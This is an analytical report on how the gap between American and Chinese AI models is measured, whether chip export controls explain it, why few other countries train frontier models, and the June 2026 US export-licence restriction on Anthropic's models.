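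### Three ways to measure the gap

Epoch AI has the longest record of the gap between American and Chinese models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long ago the best American score was last at that level, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

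A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 became the first American model to pass that score. By the end of March, Kimi K2.5 was nearly eight months behind. Kimi K2.6 then scored 151.6 in April, about five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. The result therefore depends a lot on whether the lag is measured just before or just after a Chinese release. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from below GPT-5 to almost level with GPT-5.5 Pro, then OpenAI's newest model.

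In a newer comparison, Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. This roughly compares the two countries, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed. But four months may understate the gap, which averaged eight index points. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain that much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

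Other researchers report the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 puts it at only 2.7%, based on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to their own request and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the leader has 1,500 points, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, and users would prefer the leader's answer 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that 56% unchanged but shrink the percentage gap to 1.6%. The votes are also a weak measure of ability on difficult work, since many everyday requests are easy for both models.

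Percentages based on test scores have a different weakness. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence puts China's shortfall at 10% to 15% on average over the year to spring 2026, 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, gives about 3% for October. These figures can fall simply because both sides are approaching full marks. If the leader improves from 90% to 98% and the follower from 80% to 94%, the follower's shortfall drops from 11% to 4%, even though it used to make twice as many mistakes as the leader and now makes three times as many.

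The US government runs its own tests. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine benchmarks in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind. CAISI borrows its method from school exams. It assumes that each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

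It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.

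This method handles tests of different difficulty well, but it reduces each model to a single measure of ability. CAISI also gives its five subject areas equal weight, so the one test of abstract reasoning that DeepSeek V4 took counts as much as three maths tests together. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, which writes the chip controls, and a finding that China lags far behind might suit that department. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which left it less room to favour one side.

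### What held-out tests add

DeepSeek's own results show V4 performing about as well as American models that were two months old, while CAISI's show it performing about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests, particularly held-out tests, whose questions testers keep private so developers can't train on them.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
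|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of three) | Public | 98% | 92% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber security) | Public | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | Held out | 78% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Held out | 79% | Not available | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 is seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 34 points behind on PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language. The obvious explanation is that DeepSeek trained on the public questions, either deliberately or because copies of them were in its data. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that critics on social media similarly accused Moonshot of "benchmaxxing".

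But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same pattern of scores as DeepSeek V4, and one of the largest gaps is on the public cyber security test. PortBench may therefore be hard for any model that is smaller or had less training, whichever country it comes from. Some differences between models only show up on harder tests, and keeping the questions private probably explains only part of the gap.

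CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, overall. In cyber security, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4 and about half the 80% scored by Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

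Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed an even sharper contrast a month later. In Arena's ratings it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on text and came first in designing web pages, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), for which they had asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

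These results are preliminary and cover only cyber security, and the gap may be wider in other areas. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute found open models further behind outside its narrow cyber tasks. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models, thinks open models sometimes generalize less well to unfamiliar problems. Moonshot also admitted to a "noticeable gap in user experience" between Kimi K3 and the best American models.

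### Is the lag growing?

| Date | Chinese model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First to pass GPT-4 | 14 months | Epoch AI's index |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 4 months | Comparison with OpenAI's o1 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 to 8 months | Epoch AI's index |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 5 months | Epoch AI's index |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |

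China's lag shrank during 2024, grew in 2025 and shrank again in the first half of 2026. Comparisons are safest between results from the same tester, and China was catching up in early 2026 by both Epoch AI's measure and CAISI's. But the gap in index points hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was 7.7 points ahead of DeepSeek V3.2 in December 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 in April 2026.

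Chinese developers noticed the setback of 2025. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 report on V3.2 that the gap between open and closed models appeared to be widening. Tang Jie, Z.ai's founder, said at an event in January 2026 that the gap between China and the United States might be widening. At the same event, Lin Junyang, then at Alibaba, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. CAISI had found that Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model of November 2025, was only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model from August.

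Opinion changed again after the Chinese releases of June and July. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Arena, had estimated that Chinese models were six to nine months behind, but now thought two or three months more likely, according to 观察者网's *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* (2026). In the same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive claimed a lead of six to 12 months. Both estimates suit the interests of the people who gave them. Stoica, for example, also co-founded Databricks, which helps companies use open models.

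The newest evidence is mixed. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it was ninth, behind new models from four American companies (ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026)). Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimates that China's open-weight models are now four months behind (Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). In early December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of an American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But that American model may not have been the best of its time, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis's index.

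Forecasts for China have become much more pessimistic. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says China could lag by up to nine months, and Parekh's *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) describes the American lead as growing to nine months, from three to six. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has delayed its next model. Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to regain its previous pace only in 2028.

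A nine-month lag would be longer than any in the table since 2024, but still within the range Epoch AI has observed. Establishing divergence would require the lag to keep growing through several rounds of Chinese releases. One late model from Tencent is not enough evidence, especially as Tencent has not been among China's leading model developers.

### Did the chip controls cause the lag?

China was already behind before the export controls could have had any effect, and its lag later shrank while they were in force. Its longest recorded lag, 14 months, was the time it took to catch up with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022, two months before the first controls. The lag then shrank to about four months by January 2025, even though BIS had banned the H800 in October 2023.

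That doesn't show that the controls failed, because they take years to work. Chinese developers kept using the H800s they had bought before the ban, could buy H20s until April 2025, and got more chips through smuggling and rental. Their shortage became severe only in 2025, once American laboratories had large numbers of Blackwell chips. China's lag grew that year, but new Chinese models reversed most of the increase within a few months, even though chips were still almost as hard to get.

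Without the controls, Chinese developers could have bought Nvidia's best chips since 2022 and might have caught up completely. If so, the controls caused the stable seven-month lag. The lag formula is consistent with this explanation, since it predicts a lag of about seven months for a fivefold gap in compute. But the match may be a coincidence, because the formula ignores distillation and secrecy about methods.

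In its report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to using less training compute than the leading closed models. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, links the recent slowdown in China to chip controls, according to EconoTimes. Both know the industry, but a developer has good reason to blame a chip shortage rather than its own mistakes.

It will be hard to learn much more from the next few months. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that in November 2026 the US government restricted rented chips and American companies moved against distillation. If Chinese models now fall further behind, both changes could be responsible. The formula implies that slower growth in compute adds only a month or two to the lag each year, so a sudden jump in the lag would more likely come from losing access to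 American models or rented clusters.

Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) cites analysts who consider Kimi K3 proof of the limits of chip controls. The model shows that a Chinese company can build a very good model with the chips it can get. But Artificial Analysis's ranking suggests that staying near the top takes a new model every few months, and a developer with few chips will find it harder to keep up that pace than to build one very good model.

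### Money as a rival explanation

American AI companies also have far more money. The AI Index 2026 puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. That ratio exaggerates the difference because the figures mostly count money from outside investors. They leave out what Alibaba or Tencent spend from their own income, as well as much of the Chinese state's support.

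Spending on data centres and chips is a better comparison. Rhodium Group expects the 13 listed Chinese companies it surveyed to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as the year before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Rhodium estimates that the Chinese build-out is 15% to 20% the size of the American one, so the United States is building five to seven times as much. The American lead in compute is about fivefold if China's total includes smuggled and rented chips. The difference in spending alone might therefore explain a gap of about that size, even without restrictions on chip sales.

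Chinese companies may also find it hard to keep spending at this rate. China's AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, which is roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report and less than 8% of the infrastructure spending. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are now spending more cash than they take in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared them to runners on a treadmill that keeps speeding up. Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks finance will probably matter more than chips in the long run.

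For now, though, chips seem to be the tighter limit. Some Chinese companies pay several times the American price for a B300 server, and Huawei can raise its prices. Neither would happen if Chinese companies had enough chips but too little money. Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, but CAISI notes that the stock market valued it at $65 billion in July 2026. By selling new shares worth 5% of that, Z.ai could have raised about $3.3 billion, the price of some 130,000 H100s, but it would have had trouble finding anyone who could legally deliver them.

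A developer that can't get chips also earns less and spends less, so part of the American advantage in spending and revenue may be a result of the controls. The rest has other causes, such as Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software and fierce price competition, which would remain if the controls ended.

### Does the best model decide national strength?

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that if the United States stays six months ahead, the value of its lead will depend on a few uncertain facts about the technology. A lead could be decisive if AI becomes able to improve itself rapidly and rivals cannot easily copy the results. The leader could then use its best models to develop better ones and pull away before the follower catches up. If progress levels off or copying stays easy, the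 same lead is worth far less.

Anthropic also treats the lead as critical in a 2026 paper about where the competition might stand in 2028. The company sells frontier models and has long supported strict chip controls, so its argument matches its commercial interest.

The evidence so far only partly supports the view that leads build on themselves. AI does a growing share of the research at American laboratories, which also have much more compute to run it on than Chinese laboratories do. If this had created strong feedback by early 2026, China's lag should have grown, but it shrank. The effect may be too new to show.

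Cyber security is the best current example of a short AI lead that matters. A model that finds a software flaw first lets its owner either repair the flaw or exploit it, and a rival who gains the same ability six months later may find nothing left to exploit. Clark quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that defenders have only "a short window" before open models reach today's frontier. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also warned that Claude and GPT could help attackers find and exploit software weaknesses, according to ABC News.

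Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the opposing case. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he concludes that the countries that gained most from earlier industrial revolutions were those that spread a new technology through the whole economy. Germany led in many of the chemical discoveries of the late 19th century, but in Ding's account the United States became the leading economic power because it trained many ordinary engineers and used new machinery in one industry after another. Spreading a technology this way takes decades, so being first by a few months would hardly matter. Analysts at Brookings have also argued that adoption matters more than which country has the best model.

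Chinese models are spreading. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and almost as good as the best. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. CNAS found some Chinese models selling for as little as a seventeenth of the price of similar American ones, according to 虎嗅网. But the price advantage is smaller than it looks, because a model that is cheap per token may need more tokens to finish a job. When CAISI compared the cost of completing the same tasks, DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini to 41% more expensive.

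It is also unclear how much China gains when an American company downloads a Chinese model. The company runs it on American chips and usually pays the developer nothing, and the United States gets the productivity gains. The House Homeland Security Committee sees a parallel with Huawei's telecoms equipment, which became so common in American networks that Congress had to pay for its removal. But a company can replace a downloaded model much more easily than a phone mast, so it is less dependent on the supplier. Ding's argument is mainly about domestic use, and he has been sceptical of China on that point because he thinks it is better at inventing technology than at spreading it.

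### Running models for a whole economy

Adopting AI also requires chips. If China has about 2.8 million H100e for 1.4 billion people, it has one for every 500 people. The United States has about 15 million for some 340 million people, or one for every 23. Many of the American chips serve customers abroad, and H20s are better at inference than their H100e value suggests, so the real gap in capacity per person is smaller than 22-fold, but probably still much larger than the fivefold gap in national totals.

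For China, the shortage may therefore matter more for adoption than for reaching the frontier, because millions of companies can't all run agents on the same chips at once. Alibaba expects slower cloud growth until 2028, which is an early sign of this limit. Even if Ding is right that adoption decides national strength, a divided chip market could still make the two countries diverge in how many people and businesses can use AI heavily. More efficient models and Huawei's inference chips would soften the effect.

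### Military uses

Armed forces can do a lot with models that are well behind the frontier. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and analysing military intelligence, from an old open model by the American company Meta. A year later it reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology to drive itself. Reuters also found Chinese researchers who said a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Such statements are better evidence of what the developers hope for than of what works in combat.

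Military deployment still seems limited. According to 虎嗅网, CNAS concluded in 2026 that leading Chinese models were good enough to help analyze intelligence and plan operations, but that the Chinese military had not used them widely because of their energy use and slow responses. The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Neither case shows how much the outcome depended on the model's quality.

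Chip controls probably do little to stop such uses. A thousand servers with eight H100s each could run a good open model for a large staff of analysts, and would use only about 0.3% of China's compute. The controls could matter more for large-scale cyber operations, because these use thousands of copies of a model to search for flaws at once, and better models succeed far more often.

Some dangers don't depend on the gap between the two countries. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after an American company releases a better one. CNAS notes that DeepSeek R1 scored 38.6% on a test of practical virology, against a human average of 22.6%.

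## Why do most countries that can buy the chips not train the largest models?

Companies in Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea have been able to buy Nvidia's best chips with few limits throughout the years of export controls. None of these countries has an independent developer that trains models as large as the leading American ones. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI data up to August 2026 to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of notable models. Access to chips is not sufficient, since the only country near the frontier besides the United States is China, whose access is much worse than Germany's.

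### Growth without export controls

The table uses Federal Reserve figures on known AI clusters to compare growth since the first chip controls. It converts the figures into H100s, each of which performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second.

| Region | October 2022 | July 2025 | Growth | Announced for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75,000 | 1.4 million | 19-fold | 41 million |
| China | 44,000 | 359,000 | 8-fold | Not available |
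| European Union | 12,000 | 85,000 | 7-fold | 2.6 million |
| All other countries | 15,000 | 197,000 | 13-fold | 32 million |

Almost every company in the EU could buy frontier chips freely, yet the EU's known capacity grew slightly less than China's. In July 2025, all the EU's known clusters together had less computing power than Colossus 1 had reached ten months earlier. The EU's economy is about two-thirds the size of the American one, so economic size does not explain why known American capacity is more than 16 times as large.

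A region under no export controls can therefore fall behind the United States about as fast as China did. The controls may still have affected China, because Chinese companies want more chips than they can get, while few European companies tried to buy chips on that scale. The data also cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and the Chinese figures are lower bounds.

### What else a frontier developer needs

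*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an analysis of national AI programmes, reports that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Germany could afford one, since $5 billion is about 0.1% of its yearly economic output, but it would soon need a bigger one, because a single cluster keeps a country near the frontier for only a year or two. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had roughly doubled every year since 2019, reaching $7 billion for xAI's Colossus. If that continued, the leading system of 2030 would cost $200 billion.

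Electricity prices are a smaller obstacle than European complaints suggest. At nine US cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a $4 billion cluster drawing 180 megawatts costs about $140 million a year. Woodward and Rogoyski put European industrial prices at roughly double American ones, which would add another $140 million. If the cluster lasts four years, that raises its total yearly cost by about 12%.

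Delays in getting permits and grid connections may matter more than the price of power. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data-centre projects outside the United States and found reports of serious setbacks for 12% of them. The rate was 25% in France and the Netherlands and 27% in Ireland. But it was 30% in Malaysia, which still built a large data-centre industry, so setbacks alone can't explain Europe's position.

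Britain has the talent to train the largest models. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, began in London and still has its headquarters there, but Google bought it in 2014 and supplies its chips and money. If Google's Gemini models counted as British, Britain would be among the countries that train the largest models. Britain's experience suggests that good researchers tend to end up working for whoever can give them enough compute.

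France has kept more of its talent independent. The founders of Mistral, a Paris company, came from DeepMind and Meta. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on about 3,000 H200s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would do about 9×10²⁴ operations in 90 days, roughly a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. American law didn't stop Mistral from buying thirty times as many chips. But its largest funding round before Large 3's release raised €1.7 billion, whereas Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round in May 2026.

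According to Stanford's AI Index, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. If a lack of talent were the main obstacle elsewhere, other countries should eventually benefit from this fall, but there is little sign of that yet in the largest training runs.

The size of the American cloud and internet companies is probably the best single explanation. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of them could pay for chips with revenue from advertising, shopping or software long before a frontier model earned anything. They can also rent out chips or use them for recommendations when no one needs them for training. In China, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have similar advantages, although they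 have less money and fewer chips. No company in Britain, France, Germany, Japan or South Korea is in a comparable position.

This explanation fits both the countries that train frontier models and those that don't. But only two countries train them, and both also have huge home markets and many engineers. Two cases are too few to show how much each advantage contributes.

Government supercomputers have not filled the gap. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company-owned AI systems grew 2.7-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while public ones grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, company systems grew about eight times as much as public ones over the six years. Britain, Germany and Japan were once important supercomputing countries because of their scientific machines, but they now have only marginal shares of AI supercomputing.

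American allies have also had less reason to train their own models, because they could use the best American ones. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so Chinese companies that wanted a frontier model had to build one or rely on a Chinese competitor.

South Korea may soon provide a better test. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 of its newest chips to the South Korean government and companies such as Samsung and Naver. At about 2.5 H100e each, these chips would have almost a quarter of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates for all of China. If South Korea still trains no frontier model once it has them, it will be hard to blame a simple shortage of chips.

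### Who controls the chips in other countries

In most countries, developers cannot rent AI chips from a local public cloud. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), found public cloud regions (groups of data centres whose computing power a company rents out) in 39 countries, only 30 of which had regions with AI chips. They call countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North", those with only inference chips the "Compute South", and those with none the "Compute Desert".

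The United States and China had 49 regions with AI chips, and all other countries together had 52. These counts don't show how the chips are divided, because one region can have a few hundred chips and another a hundred thousand. The study also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers. A country in the Compute North has the right kind of chip but may not have enough of them to train a frontier model.

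Many data centres outside the United States belong to American companies or depend on them. Richardson and colleagues collected public information, up to the third quarter of 2024, on 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total.

| Nationality of operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 5% | 0% |
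| Domestic, outside China | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the investment, so American companies tend to run the biggest ones. Richardson and colleagues combine the 48% share with another source's estimate that 54% of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. If American companies also run 48% of the capacity elsewhere, the US government could claim some legal authority over about 76% of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This figure is rough because it uses investment as a substitute for computing power, and the host country can contest an American claim. The American share could also be considerably higher than 48%, because so many operators are unknown.

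A data centre that Microsoft runs near Tokyo adds to the computing power in Japan but not necessarily to Japan's AI programme. Japanese developers can rent chips there only on Microsoft's terms and must compete with Microsoft's other customers for them. Announced plans for 2030 would give countries outside the United States, China and the EU almost 80% as much capacity as the United States, but many of the new sites will presumably serve American companies too.

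Governments try to change this with "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for computing projects that non-American governments support to further national interests. Epoch AI puts such projects at around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies rather than states seem to own most of the chips. In CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects, as summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for more than two-thirds of the disclosed investment, and about 70% of the projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. CNAS concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to avoid American clouds mostly becomes dependent on another part of the American supply chain.

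### The Gulf, the European Union and India

The Gulf states have money and energy, so they bargain with Washington for chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has also agreed with the United States on a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the campus could run about 2.5 million B300s, or more than 6 million H100 equivalents, over twice the estimate for China in April 2026.

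In return for the chips, the United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft of the agreement reserved only a fifth of the 500,000 chips a year for the Emirati company G42 and left the rest to American companies. If G42's 100,000 chips were B300s, they could still match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about two months.

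The Emirates has not yet trained a model on that scale. In September 2023, a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, an open model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took about 3.8×10²⁴ operations, a little less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The Falcon models of 2024 and 2025 were much smaller, although the largest American training runs had grown more than twentyfold since GPT-4.

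The Emirates was thus closest to the frontier just before the United States began to require licences for chip exports there, in November 2023. That timing fits the claim that chip access matters. However, the institute had trained Falcon 180B on chips rented from Amazon and could have rented them again, so a change of priorities may be part of the explanation. Saudi Arabia started later. Its state-backed company HUMAIN has released Arabic-language models and plans to invest more than $100 billion and build 2,200 megawatts of capacity.

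The European Union wants to build public-private "gigafactories", large computing centres that researchers and companies can use. In November 2026 the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen now planned seven, for about €30 billion. Under an earlier plan for four or five, each would have had about 100,000 chips. Seven of that size would have about 700,000 chips in total, spread across several countries, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski note that Colossus 2 already has some 550,000 at one site.

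With B300s, a single gigafactory would have about 250,000 H100e, enough for a training run like Grok 4's but only slightly more than Colossus 1 had in February 2025. If the first one opened in 2028, it would be about three years behind the record. Europe could then train a model equal to the frontier models of 2025, and perhaps a much better one if methods keep improving.

The gigafactories don't exist yet. European researchers have used existing public supercomputers to train models much smaller than the largest ones. EuroLLM-9B, which covers all the EU's official languages, has 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Its training took roughly 2×10²³ operations, at most a fortieth of what Mistral probably used for Large 3.

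India spends less and spreads its chips more widely. Its government shares a subsidised pool of about 38,000 chips among startups, universities and researchers. The largest early grant gave Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, 4,096 H100s for six months. If Sarvam had used all of them for one training run at 40% utilisation, it could have done 2.6×10²⁵ operations, slightly more than the estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

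The largest model that Sarvam presented in February 2026 had 105 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. This gap is one of the clearest signs that other things besides chips matter, but the comparison is a little unfair to Sarvam. A developer also needs compute for experiments, and Moonshot had already trained several large models. Sarvam also had a different goal, to build Indian-language models for areas such as health and education, where being a year behind the frontier may not matter much.

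Of the three strategies, only the Gulf's could soon put enough chips in one place to train a frontier model. It also depends most on continued American approval.

### Southeast Asia and Brazil after the November rule

In November 2026, the United States introduced a new licence requirement for five countries, none of which was close to training a frontier model. The rule mainly threatens their data-centre business. Malaysia probably has the most to lose, because much of its data-centre growth came from Chinese customers such as ByteDance. If the rule lasts, American cloud companies will probably run a larger share of Malaysia's data centres, because they can still import chips without the new licence. Malaysian developers will then be more likely to rent from them.

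In the short run, developers in the region might even benefit from the chips that data centres can no longer rent to Chinese customers, but few of these developers could use tens of thousands of chips.

The rule changes little for the models Singapore already makes. AI Singapore, a national research programme, bases its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages on open models from other countries, including Alibaba's Qwen. Adapting a model takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train one from scratch. A licence requirement would matter far more if Singapore decided to build a frontier model, because the developer could not be sure of getting the next generation of chips.

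Brazil is in much the same position. Rio de Janeiro's city government released an open model in June 2026 that it had also built on Qwen. Larger Brazilian projects now have to allow for delays and possible refusals, which makes them harder to finance.

The Southeast Asian governments have chosen to cooperate. Singapore said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer checks on data centres. Malaysia is investigating whether imported chips were re-exported, and Indonesian officials who searched a Megaspeed office found server racks with the chips missing. This may help these countries get licences, but BIS has not promised to lift the licence requirement in return.

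### When a model needs an export licence

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to a running AI model for the first time. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

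The licence requirement lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later the department wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to a letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on 1 July. The company also promised to give the government its frontier models for testing before release, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

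Foreign customers can therefore use Anthropic's public models without a licence in December 2026, but the government still has the legal power it used in June. It also influences releases less formally. It asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Under a June executive order, it also asks developers to let it examine new models for up to 30 days before they give other trusted partners access (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

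The White House finished the detailed rules for this voluntary review in August but has kept them secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the rules prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The administration had asked developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release but has since dropped that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

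A government can cut off access to a model much faster than access to computing power. Chips a country has already bought keep working after an export ban, while access to a model on an American company's servers can end overnight. The June order made no exception for allies. In the ChinaTalk podcast *Emergency Pod*, Schneider (2026) relays the complaint that Canadians could not use the models while the chips needed to make them could still reach China through loopholes.

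Competitors immediately took advantage. According to Lawfare, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day as a model without borders, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised one free of "the risk of export controls". Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 long before the order, so the order can have affected only when it was released and how it was marketed. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are now looking for more reliable suppliers. That is plausible, but an outage of less than three weeks may not persuade many of them to accept a weaker model.

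Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. Europe, though a US ally, paid for its own system, Galileo, because the United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis. But a navigation satellite remains useful for a decade or more, while a frontier model can fall behind within months, so a European competitor to Fable would need new funding every year.

A cheaper form of insurance is to keep copies of good open models and enough chips to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that covering a government's most sensitive work this way would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. Switching from the best closed models to the best open ones would set a country back by about four months, according to Epoch AI's recent measure. Most of those open models are Chinese, though, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering restrictions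 on them as well.
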